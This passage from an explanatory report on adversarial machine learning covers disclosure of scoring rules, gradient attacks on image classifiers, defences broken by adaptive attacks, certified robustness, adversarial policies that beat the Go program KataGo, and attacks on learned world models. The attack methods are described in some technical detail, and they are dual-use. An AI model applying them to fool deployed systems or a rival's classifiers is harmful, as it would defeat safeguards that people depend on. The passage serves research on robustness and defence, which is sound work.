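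Ghalme and colleagues measured the effect of secrecy using 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper and simulated applicants who estimated the rule from examples of other people's results. When each applicant had only a few examples, secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 examples each, the loss was still about 4 points. Applicants with few social connections did worst, because they saw the fewest results. Secrecy can also raise accuracy. The bank in the example would gain from it if it had naively set the threshold at 600, because some people below 600 would guess wrong and not bother to game the rule. The finding that secrecy lowers accuracy applies to an owner who designs the rule for people who know it and then hides it.

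Secrecy can also make it harder for the owner to learn. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies an owner who keeps updating a rule while applicants respond to a weighted average of past versions. If the rule is public, applicants who can't win approval have no reason to change their data, so the owner sees it unaltered. If the rule is hidden, they may change their data anyway, and the owner can't tell which of several starting points they came from. In the worst case, mistakes grow by a factor of up to k, the largest number of starting points from which people can reach the same data, or by 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how slowly applicants forget old rules. With γ at 0.9, the second factor is about ten. An ordinary lender might see a much smaller effect.

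*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) considers an owner who publishes a set of possible rules and privately picks one, like a firm that announces an interview on either problem-solving or algorithms. Cautious applicants prepare for both, and those who would find this too much work don't try. In some cases the owner makes more accurate decisions this way than if nobody could change their data at all. The best policy is generally between full disclosure and full secrecy. The set works like Shannon's family of ciphers, with the choice of rule as the key, but an owner who applies the same choice to everyone will soon reveal it through the results.

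### What disclosure costs in practice

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them if it classified them as, for example, high earners. When participants knew the details of the rule, standard rules lost an average of 23 percent of their predictive performance, while rules designed to anticipate gaming lost about 8 percent.

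To design these rules, Björkegren and colleagues first paid people to change particular habits, to see which were easy to fake. Each extra US cent offered per text message added about 25 texts a week, while each extra cent per person called during working hours added half a person. They then assumed that someone who would normally do something x times does it x + β/c times when the rule gives it weight β, where c is the cost of faking it. They chose the weights that would predict best after this change. The percentages need some care because not all the rules predicted well to begin with. The simple ones predicted a person's overall phone activity well but explained only about 2 percent of the variation in income. The researchers have since revised the paper and renamed it *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*.

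A company can disclose a rule without losing profit if the rule already suits the people who follow it. From December 2026, a European Union directive requires ride-hailing companies to explain the main parameters of their automated decisions to drivers. Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, simulated 500 drivers in Manhattan, each run by a language model that tried to maximise its own income. Drivers declined about 80 percent of the company's requests to move to another area when they could not read the rules, and 25 percent when they could. Disclosure reduced the company's profit by 3.7 percent if it sent drivers to places where it had just lost customers, but did not reduce profit if it sent them where it forecast demand.

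*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that owners who object to disclosure can be expected to exaggerate the risk of gaming when secrecy also hides their own mistakes and biases. Secrecy also may not last. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports reconstructed the model that sets health insurance premiums for millions of Kenyans after obtaining its training data and list of variables.

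Still, disclosure can be expensive. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of Colombia, where people manipulated the eligibility rule for social programmes after local officials learned how it worked. The sums involved came to 7 percent of the national health and social security budget.

Publishing a rule and allowing for faking works best when everyone finds it about equally hard to fake. In the Kenyan experiment, people at the 90th percentile found faking 2.5 times easier than those at the 10th. If some of the bank's applicants could add 100 points to their scores and others only 40, a threshold of 640 would admit skilled fakers with a true score of 540, while a threshold of 700 would reject less skilled ones with a true score of 650. No published threshold would be right for both groups. A state trying to fool a rival's AI system would probably be among the skilled fakers, since it can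 spend far more on a disguise than a loan applicant can.

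## Image classifiers and defences that attackers can study

A loan applicant who reads a published scoring rule still has to work out what to fake, but an attacker who has an image classifier's weights can have a computer search for an adversarial example. This might be a photograph of a horse, altered in a way people don't notice, that the model labels a truck. Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to build classifiers that resist such images. They usually release the code for their defences, which other researchers then attack, so the field has a long record of how defences perform when attackers can read everything.

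Most of the experiments use two public collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures in ten classes, such as horses, ships and trucks. Each picture is stored as 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, which give the brightness of red, green and blue at every pixel. ImageNet has larger pictures in 1,000 classes. By convention, an attacker may change each number by up to 8 in a CIFAR-10 picture and up to 4 in an ImageNet picture.

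### Computing an attack from the weights

Developers train a network by adjusting its weights to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to increase the loss, by repeating the step

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, y is the correct label, L is the loss and α is the step size. The *gradient* ∇ₓL measures how the loss changes when each of the picture's numbers changes slightly. The attacker moves every number a little in the direction that increases the loss, and Proj pulls back any number that has moved further than the rules allow. Calculating the gradient directly requires the weights.

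A simplified example shows how much an attacker gains by knowing the weights. Suppose the score for "horse" were a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and every weight were either +w or −w. An attacker who knows the signs can change every number in the direction that lowers the score, for a total drop of 3,072 × (8/255) × w, or about 96w. An attacker who guesses the signs at random typically shifts the score by only √3,072 × (8/255) × w, or about 1.7w, because most of the changes cancel out. Real networks are more complicated, but Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that adversarial examples exist because networks behave in a largely linear way, much like this sum.

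RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, includes one ordinary model for comparison. That model labels 94.78 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, and none of them after an attack.

### Defences that failed once someone studied them

Since the attacker's search follows the gradient, many designers tried to make the gradient useless. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. The designers of all nine had argued that their defences would hold against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, meaning that the attacker's usual calculation gave no answer, or a random or misleading one. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly.

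One of the seven defences converted each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, like the column in a thermometer. This conversion jumps from one value to the next, so it has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues used the real conversion to classify a picture but a smooth approximation to calculate the gradient, which was accurate enough to guide the search. The designers had reported 80 percent accuracy under attack for their strongest version, but the new attack reduced it to 30 percent.

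Another defence relied on fresh random draws, the best candidate for an AI system's key. It resized each picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position inside a blank border before classifying it. The designers thought an attack covering all the possibilities would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws and found altered pictures that fooled the model under nearly all of them. Accuracy fell from 32.8 percent to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model got the same picture wrong ten times out of ten. The attacker didn't need to know the draws because the model had much the same weaknesses however it resized the picture.

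Defences of this kind make adversarial examples harder to find but no less common. Pavlovic proposed that a fully legible system could rely on attacks being hard to work out. That difficulty would have to last, and these defences failed before the conference that had accepted them took place.

Designers then began to test their defences more carefully. The share who tried adaptive attacks, which are built with knowledge of the particular defence, rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all thirteen of the defences they chose from recent papers at the main conferences. Most of these defences added no robustness. The attackers needed no new techniques, but they had to study each defence and adjust the attack to it, and no single method would have broken all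 thirteen.

One of the thirteen defences kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the picture then made the output jump, so the gradient gave little useful information. Its designers reported 50 percent accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random variations of the picture at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16 percent. A second defence rejected a picture if adding random noise changed the model's scores in a suspicious way, and its designers reported that it caught 71.4 percent of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues made altered pictures whose scores imitated those of an ordinary picture from another class, and the defence caught none of them. A third defence used so much randomness that it got an unaltered picture wrong with a probability of 5 to 10 percent, so an attacker could submit the same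 picture until the defence got it wrong.

*Adversarial training* is the defence that has lasted. At each stage of training, the developers attack the current model and then train it to label the attacked pictures correctly. This hides nothing from the attacker, who can still calculate a good gradient, but fewer of the permitted changes fool the model. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness reported for the best-known version, and measured its accuracy under attack at 47 percent. RobustBench now lists that version at 44 percent, after years in which attacks have improved.

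### The best accuracy under attack

RobustBench tests its entries with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that have access to the model. In April 2026 the top CIFAR-10 entry, which dates from 2024, classified 93.68 percent of unaltered pictures correctly and 73.71 percent under attack. An attacker who can read this model can still fool it on about one in five test pictures. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the top entry classified 75.22 percent of unaltered pictures correctly and 42.66 percent under attack.

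These figures are upper limits, because a better attack may exist. The second-placed CIFAR-10 entry scored 75.28 percent on the standard attacks, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to its design reduced this to 73.10 percent. An adapted attack also reduced another entry's score from 71.28 to 64.20 percent. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that networks are still far less robust than human vision.

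Their explanation is that a network accepts far more pictures as, say, a cat than a person would. Pictures of real cats vary in roughly 20 independent ways. The pictures that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently calls a cat vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible ways, and most of them look like noise to a person. These pictures fill almost the whole space, so any photograph of a dog is close to one of them. Among 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted a narrower range of pictures, but even the most robust accepted a far wider range than people do. This correlation doesn't prove that narrowing the range would make a network robust. The explanation would also account for why attacks on one network so often work on another.

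Making a model robust also reduces its accuracy on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with undefended models of the same or similar architecture. The defended models were less accurate by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test. The gap was 7.6 points on the main CIFAR-10 test and 8.5 on ImageNet. An owner who expects few attacks might reasonably decide that robustness isn't worth this loss of accuracy.

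More computing power improves robustness slowly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the model that leads the CIFAR-10 table on 300 million synthetic pictures. They estimated that matching human performance with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips, and that accuracy under attack would level off near 90 percent. In a small test, people also got about 10 percent of the attacked pictures wrong because the attack had changed them so much that the original label no longer fitted, so a perfect score on this benchmark is neither possible nor desirable.

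### What secrecy is worth

An owner can also withhold the weights, the type of defence, or even whether there is one. Papernot described how attackers without the weights can still prepare their images on a substitute model. This is called a *transfer attack*, and the substitute is usually trained on the same public data as the target.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much an attacker gains by learning only whether the target has a defence. They ran nine transfer attacks using 181 models, 92 undefended and 89 defended. They set aside 18 as substitutes and attacked the rest. The table shows how much the attacks raised the error rate, in percentage points, averaged over all nine.

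| Target | Substitute | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Undefended | 71.4 | 33.2 |
| Undefended | Defended | 19.3 | 7.1 |
| Defended | Undefended | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Defended | Defended | 8.1 | 4.0 |

The attacker does best with a substitute model that matches the target in whether it is defended. Earlier tests had mostly used undefended substitutes and so underestimated the danger to defended models. The substitute needn't use the same defence as the target, and its degree of robustness made little difference.

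Fenaux and colleagues used a zero-sum game to measure the value of keeping the defender's choice of model secret. The defender picks a defended or undefended model, and the attacker picks a defended or undefended substitute. They compared the result when both choose at once with the result when the attacker sees the defender's choice first. For one of the strongest attacks on ImageNet, the target model misclassified the following percentages of pictures.

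| Attacker's substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the defender always uses a defended model and the attacker knows it, the error rate is 36.41 percent. If the choice is secret, the defender can lower the error rate by 0.34 points, to 36.07 percent, by using an undefended model 21.5 percent of the time. The attacker then does equally well with either substitute.

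Knowing the target's status helped the attacker in five of the nine attacks on CIFAR-10, by an average of 0.46 points, and in six of the nine on ImageNet, by an average of 0.33. The knowledge made no difference in the other attacks, so the average gain across all nine was about 0.25 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.22 on ImageNet. An attacker who can choose the best of the nine attacks gains nothing from the knowledge on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

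Fenaux and colleagues conclude that hiding whether a model is defended helps the defender. This is true in their game, but the gain is small and comes from requiring an open defender to announce a definite choice. By the minimax theorem, a defender who announced only the odds, 21.5 percent undefended and 78.5 percent defended, would do exactly as well as one who said nothing. The same theorem makes the Cepheus poker strategy safe to publish.

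It is also easy to find out whether a model is defended. On CIFAR-10, an attack prepared on an undefended substitute model fools an undefended target 77 percent of the time on average, but a defended one only 15 percent of the time. An attacker who can submit half a dozen test pictures would therefore usually learn whether the target is defended. Fenaux and colleagues assume the attacker gets a single attempt, which is realistic in some situations, such as when someone shows a forged document once at a border.

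Knowing a model's weights helps an attacker far more than knowing whether the model is defended. According to Bunzel's figures, the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench average 87 percent accuracy on unaltered pictures and 53 percent when AutoAttack can use their weights, a loss of 34 points. Without access to the weights, the best transfer attack in the Fenaux study lowered the accuracy of defended CIFAR-10 models by 17 points. On ImageNet the corresponding losses are 26 and 8 points. Access to the weights therefore gained the attacker another 17 or 18 points, about fifty times as much as knowing whether the model was defended. The two studies used overlapping but not identical sets of models, so the comparison is approximate.

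Hiding the weights of an undefended model may achieve very little. One transfer attack, which depended on a good substitute model, raised the error rate of undefended CIFAR-10 models from 6 to 98 percent without using their weights. Tramèr and colleagues warn that transfer attacks are often weak unless the substitute closely resembles the target, and that even the best usually succeed less than half the time against the sort of defences they studied. A model trained on private data would probably be harder to imitate than the public models in these experiments.

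Fenaux and colleagues suggest that mixing several different defences would help more than mixing defended and undefended models, but they didn't test this. Earlier work gives the idea some support. In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) trained detectors for spam and malicious PDF files, with parameters drawn at random from a calculated distribution. These detectors balanced missed attacks and false alarms better than the best fixed classifiers of the time, but they could still fail as the random resizing did. Other designers build a secret key into the classifier itself.

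### Guarantees that survive full disclosure

A model has *certified robustness* for a picture if its owner can prove that no change below a stated size will alter the model's answer. The proof covers every attack within that limit, including ones nobody has invented yet, so publishing the proof does not weaken the guarantee.

The most widely applicable method is *randomised smoothing*, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed exactly. It turns any classifier f into a more stable classifier g as follows:

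1. Take a picture x and make many copies of it.
2. Add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
3. Run f on every noisy copy and count the labels.
4. Answer with the most common label.

Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability of the second most common. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every altered picture within the distance

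R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the picture's numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution's cumulative function. Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 because a normal variable falls below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean 90 percent of the time. If σ = 0.5 and f calls 90 percent of the noisy copies "horse" and 10 percent "deer", then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

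The method works because a picture and a slightly altered version of it look much alike under heavy noise. If f labels 90 percent of the noisy copies of the original "horse", it must also label many of the altered picture's copies "horse", because the two sets of copies largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out that, in the worst case consistent with the 90 percent figure, f labels a noisy copy of the altered picture "horse" with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − d/σ), where d is the size of the alteration and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.5, this probability is 75 percent for d = 0.3. It falls to half at about d = 0.64, and beyond that the majority could change.

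The proof assumes nothing about f, so an attacker may know the weights, the value of σ and the whole procedure. The random-resizing defence also let attackers know everything except the random draws, but the only evidence that it worked was that its designers' own attacks had failed. With smoothing, the owner still needs to keep the noise for the next picture unpredictable, so the noise acts as a key that changes with every picture. The owner can only estimate p_A from a sample of noisy copies, and an attacker who knew the sample in advance could look for an alteration that fooled the classifier on those particular copies.

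The number of noisy copies sampled also limits the radius an owner can certify. If 100 copies all get the same label, the owner can be 99.9 percent confident only that p_A is at least 0.933. With σ = 0.5, that certifies a radius of 0.75. Ten thousand copies with the same label certify a radius of 1.6, so a hundred times as much computing roughly doubles the radius.

More noise allows a larger radius but makes pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues reported these results for ImageNet, choosing the best σ for each radius.

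| Radius | Certified accuracy (%) | Ordinary accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 57 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 44 |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly with a guarantee of at least a given radius. The undefended ImageNet models in the Fenaux study averaged 76 percent ordinary accuracy. Certified accuracy was roughly 9 points lower than that at a radius of 0.5 and over 30 points lower at a radius of 3.

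Later versions first remove most of the noise with a *diffusion model*, a network trained to clean up noisy pictures, and then use a strong existing classifier. In 2023 a group that included Carlini, Tramèr and Kolter used this approach to certify 71 percent of ImageNet test pictures at a radius of 0.5. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) builds on the same combination, with a classifier that scores 88.6 percent on clean pictures. Letting the system vote five times on each noisy copy raised certified accuracy but lowered ordinary accuracy. Results are much better on easy problems such as handwritten digits, where *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) lists a method that certifies 97 percent at a radius of 0.75, compared with 69 percent for plain smoothing.

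Developers can also certify some small networks directly, without adding noise. One such CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench classifies only 44.73 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy is provably at least 32.24 percent when an attacker can change every number by up to 8 brightness steps. The best attacks reduce it to 32.64 percent, so its true accuracy under attack lies between those two figures. Nobody has comparably tight bounds for the leading model, which scores 73.71 percent under attack.

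### Attacks that the guarantees leave out

The certified changes are very small. A radius of 1.0 covers changing one number from its lowest value to its highest, or 1,000 numbers by 8 brightness steps each. An ImageNet picture, at the size these models usually take, has 150,528 numbers. Changing every one by a single step gives a distance of √150,528/255, or about 1.5, which is outside that radius. The model may well classify the changed picture correctly, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

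A certificate also shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. The 2021 survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defences in computer vision* describes the Shadow Attack, which Ghiasi and colleagues developed against certified defences. The attack makes large changes that look natural to a person, such as smooth shifts in shading, and moves the picture well outside the original's certified region. The new picture can then receive the wrong label with its own certificate. The theorem still holds, but the certificate would mislead an owner who treated it as evidence that nobody had tampered with the picture.

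Real attackers seldom have to keep their changes small. A malware writer can alter any part of the program as long as it still works, and someone trying to get past a camera can wear different clothes or stand at a different angle. Training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against others. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines provable guarantees, practical robustness and scalability for systems that handle both images and text.

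Carlini and colleagues accept that rules limiting attackers to small changes match real threats poorly. They defend the rules as a minimum standard, since a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. If a rival has inspected a military classifier's weights, even a strong certificate would leave most of the danger in place. The rival could paint or cover its vehicles, changing the image far more than any certified radius covers, and test each disguise on its own copy of the model before using it.

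## A superhuman Go program beaten by opponents trained against it

In 2022, researchers trained an opponent that amateurs could beat but that won nearly every game against KataGo, the strongest program for the board game Go that anyone could download. KataGo could be exploited even though it looks ahead through possible continuations before each move, unlike an image classifier, and had learned the game by playing millions of times against a copy of itself.

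In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The Go program KataGo uses a neural network to assign a probability to each possible move in a position and estimate the chance of winning. A search procedure then explores continuations and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Users set the number of *visits*, or steps of exploration, per move. KataGo's programmers gave it the exact rules, so the part of its world model that can be wrong is the network's estimate of who is winning.

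### How the attackers trained their opponent

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked an unchanging copy of KataGo with what they call grey-box access. They could run its network on any position and see the outputs, but they didn't use its weights, so they couldn't calculate gradients as attackers of image classifiers do. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access.

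Wang and colleagues' opponent, the *adversary*, started with random weights. It played against the fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. A beginner learns little from losing almost every game to a superhuman program, so Wang and colleagues started with early versions of KataGo, which were available because its developers publish its whole training history. As the adversary improved, they moved on to stronger versions, and then to versions with more search.

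Training the first adversary took 20 days on one V100, a data-centre chip, or 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the adversary won 99.9 percent of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

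The researchers repeated the training against the repaired program. Training the new adversary took 2,223 chip-days, 14 percent as many as training KataGo. It found an entirely different flaw, and its attack also worked on KataGo without the repair. These are its results against the unrepaired program.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
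| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it uses 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits, each move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The adversary used 600 visits per move. More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes positions in which KataGo still missed the right move after a billion visits.

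### The flaw in judging circular groups

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large group of stones that closes into a ring, usually around some of the adversary's own stones. The adversary then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, long after a person would have seen the danger.

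The ring shape itself seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal calculations on a position with a ring and on the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The calculations were fairly similar through the network's 25th layer, then differed strongly in a few places in the 26th.

Apart from this method, the adversary plays badly. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, shows Tony Wang, a novice, beating it convincingly. KataGo beats professionals but loses to this adversary, so a ranking by ordinary strength would not have revealed KataGo's weakness.

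### Using the flaw without access

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo player unaffiliated with the team. Pelrine even won after giving KataGo nine handicap stones, which are extra stones placed on the board at the start. For comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in Shin's favour and KataGo limited to 20 seconds a move. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reported the match in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

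The method also works on other programs. Pelrine beat Leela Zero set to 100,000 visits a move, and other people have used circular groups to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, a closed program from the Chinese company Tencent. The automated adversary carried over less well, winning 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, because it chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies.

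Access to KataGo therefore mattered for finding the flaw. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019 with no known case of anyone exploiting the flaw, and the adversary found it by repeatedly playing a copy. Once people understood the flaw, they could exploit it without a copy. A closed program is still exposed if a rival can study an open one trained in a similar way.

Hiding KataGo's exact choice of move with random draws would probably not have helped much. The adversary won even though it predicted KataGo's replies by assuming that KataGo didn't search, which was false in almost every game that mattered.

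### Three attempted repairs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new adversaries against each one. The adversaries again had access to the network's outputs but not its weights. The researchers wanted a program that makes no game-losing blunder a person would avoid and that an adversary trained with little computing power cannot beat.

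KataGo's developers had already tried one of these defences. From December 2022, they started 0.08 percent of KataGo's training games from positions where the circular attack was under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it for another 1,155 chip-days, about half as many as its original training took, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues did the same against the December 2023 network and won 65 percent at that setting, or 27 percent at 65,536 visits, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. The developers added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training, but another adversary beat the May 2024 network.

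One adversary also found a flaw unrelated to rings. KataGo would give away two stones in a position where it needed to capture one back, even though a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbade it. This adversary used 6 percent as much computing as KataGo's training and won 91 percent of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but it did worse against deeper search.

In the next defence, Tseng and colleagues repeated the cycle of attack and repair nine times. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, the final program beat all the earlier adversaries in nearly every game, but two new adversaries beat it. Training one of them used 26 percent as much computation as training the program. Training the other used less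 than 5 percent, and it won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096.

The remaining defence replaced the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Its developer suspected that such a network learned a local method of judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program around a *transformer*, in which any part of the board can directly influence any other, until it reached the level of top human players. The original adversary, which had not been trained against this program, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78 percent at a much higher number of visits.

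| Defence | New adversary's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Training on attack positions (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

### Whether patching converges

Repairs do make attacks harder. The undefended KataGo lost 82 percent of games even at a million visits, so the first two figures in the table are improvements. Training against any one known attack also takes little compute. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more of this training would make successful attacks impractical.

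The attack-and-repair cycle took the defender a lot of computing, though, because finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them. All nine adversaries in the cycle used rings, which varied in size, location and the stones inside them. People see these variations as minor, and a novice can easily learn to defend against them, but KataGo seems to have learned each one separately. If rings differed in only ten independent ways with two options each, there would be 1,024 kinds, and nine rounds of training would cover few of them.

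In theory, an idealised form of self-play comes ever closer to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. The method that produced the poker program Cepheus does the same, because it returns to every decision point in the game. KataGo cannot do this because Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. It has to generalise from the few it meets, and two copies of KataGo seldom build large rings of stones against each other. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the underlying cause of its weakness is training against a single, identical opponent. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while others try to exploit it.

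Retraining worked as a partial change of key. The first adversary went from winning almost every game to winning none of 50 against a retrained network with only 32 visits. The protection lasted until the attackers could query the new version. Retraining a closed system often might keep automated attacks out of date much of the time, but people can adapt the general idea, as Pelrine did by reproducing several of the newer attacks.

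FAR.AI, a research non-profit whose staff worked on both Go studies, published a general forecast in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It estimated a 35 percent chance that the problem is never solved, a 20 percent chance that it is solved before AI transforms society, and a 45 percent chance that it is solved later. "Solved" here means only that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. These are subjective guesses made before the three defences failed.

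In April 2026 the KataGo project's training site listed more than 93 million training games and a new, larger network. The site rates each network by its games against other KataGo networks, so the ratings are weak evidence of how a network would do against an opponent trained to exploit it. That summer the project released a transformer network, and AI Sensei, a service that analyses people's Go games, reported fewer misreadings of complicated fights after adopting it. This transformer is far stronger than the one Tseng and colleagues beat, but their result makes it doubtful that changing the architecture alone removed the flaw.

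Other games show a similar gap between ordinary strength and resistance to a dedicated opponent. In the card game Legends of Code and Magic, programs that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to beat them, according to *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), though the researchers ran this test only once per program. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained opponent beat one fighting-game program in more than 90 percent of matches. People also beat such programs fairly consistently by defending and timing low kicks well.

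A program's weakness can be a hidden assumption about the other player. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), a program for a coin-collecting game earned a reward of 240 when playing with a copy of itself, but only 4.6 with an adversary that exploited its reliance on both players circling each other clockwise. The researchers had ruled out adversaries that simply sabotage the game.

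### What a rival gains by reading a world model

A system that plans ahead steers towards situations it estimates to be good for its owner. Its opponent wants situations that the system rates highly but that are actually bad for the owner, so that the system chooses a path that leads to a loss. An opponent who has the system's world model can calculate its estimate for any situation, and then needs only a way to learn the true value. In Go, the opponent can do this by playing the position out. In a military setting, a rival could draw on its own knowledge, because much of the owner's world model would describe the rival, which knows its own plans and equipment better than the owner does.

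Planning can also find such errors without an opponent. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies agents that plan with learned world models, which predict from experience how a scene will change after each action. The planner tries 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcomes, generates similar ones, and repeats. On a task where the agent had to get through a door between two rooms, the plan worked for 56 percent of problems after 11 repetitions but only 39 percent after 30, even though the predicted outcome kept improving. Longer searches find more sequences that look good only because the model's predictions about them are wrong.

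The model's own score was no better than chance at telling plans that had gone bad from plans that still worked. Tian and colleagues then trained a small network to infer the actions from the predicted scenes, and penalised plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones. This raised success on the door task from 39 to 76 percent. The problem was serious in seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner they tested.

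An attacker who has a model's weights can cause errors deliberately. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) attacked four learned world models, including Nvidia's Cosmos 3, which was trained on real robot data. Each has an *encoder*, which turns a camera image into a compact internal description, and a *predictor*, which estimates how an action will change that description. Rathbun and colleagues altered images slightly so that the encoder described a different situation from the real one. With three of the models, they could also make the predictor treat one action as another.

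In one test, a simulated arm had to reach a target. The world model gave a suitable plan a score of 18.6 and an unsuitable one 6.0. After the attack, which changed each pixel value in the image by at most 16 out of 255, the suitable plan scored 2.6 and the unsuitable one 11.1. The unsuitable plan scored higher in 90 percent of cases on this task, and in 63 and 77 percent on two others.

Training the predictor to resist these attacks can't stop them, because if the encoder gives two different situations the same description, any predictor must make the same forecast for both. Rathbun and colleagues instead trained the encoder to describe an altered image as it would the original, which cut the three rates to 15, 13 and 7 percent. They didn't test attackers who lack the weights, and their attempts to corrupt an agent's training through its world model were inconclusive.

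The history of image defences suggests caution about these repairs, because a system can look safe when it has only been tested against a weak attack. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automated the choice of attack and its settings for agents with learned world models. On 46 video-game and simulated control tasks, the measured loss of reward was roughly twice that found with a baseline search.

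### Planning for the worst of several models

A planner can allow for errors by using a set of world models and choosing the plan that does best under whichever model is least favourable. If M is the set and J(π, m) is the result of plan π when model m is correct, the planner chooses

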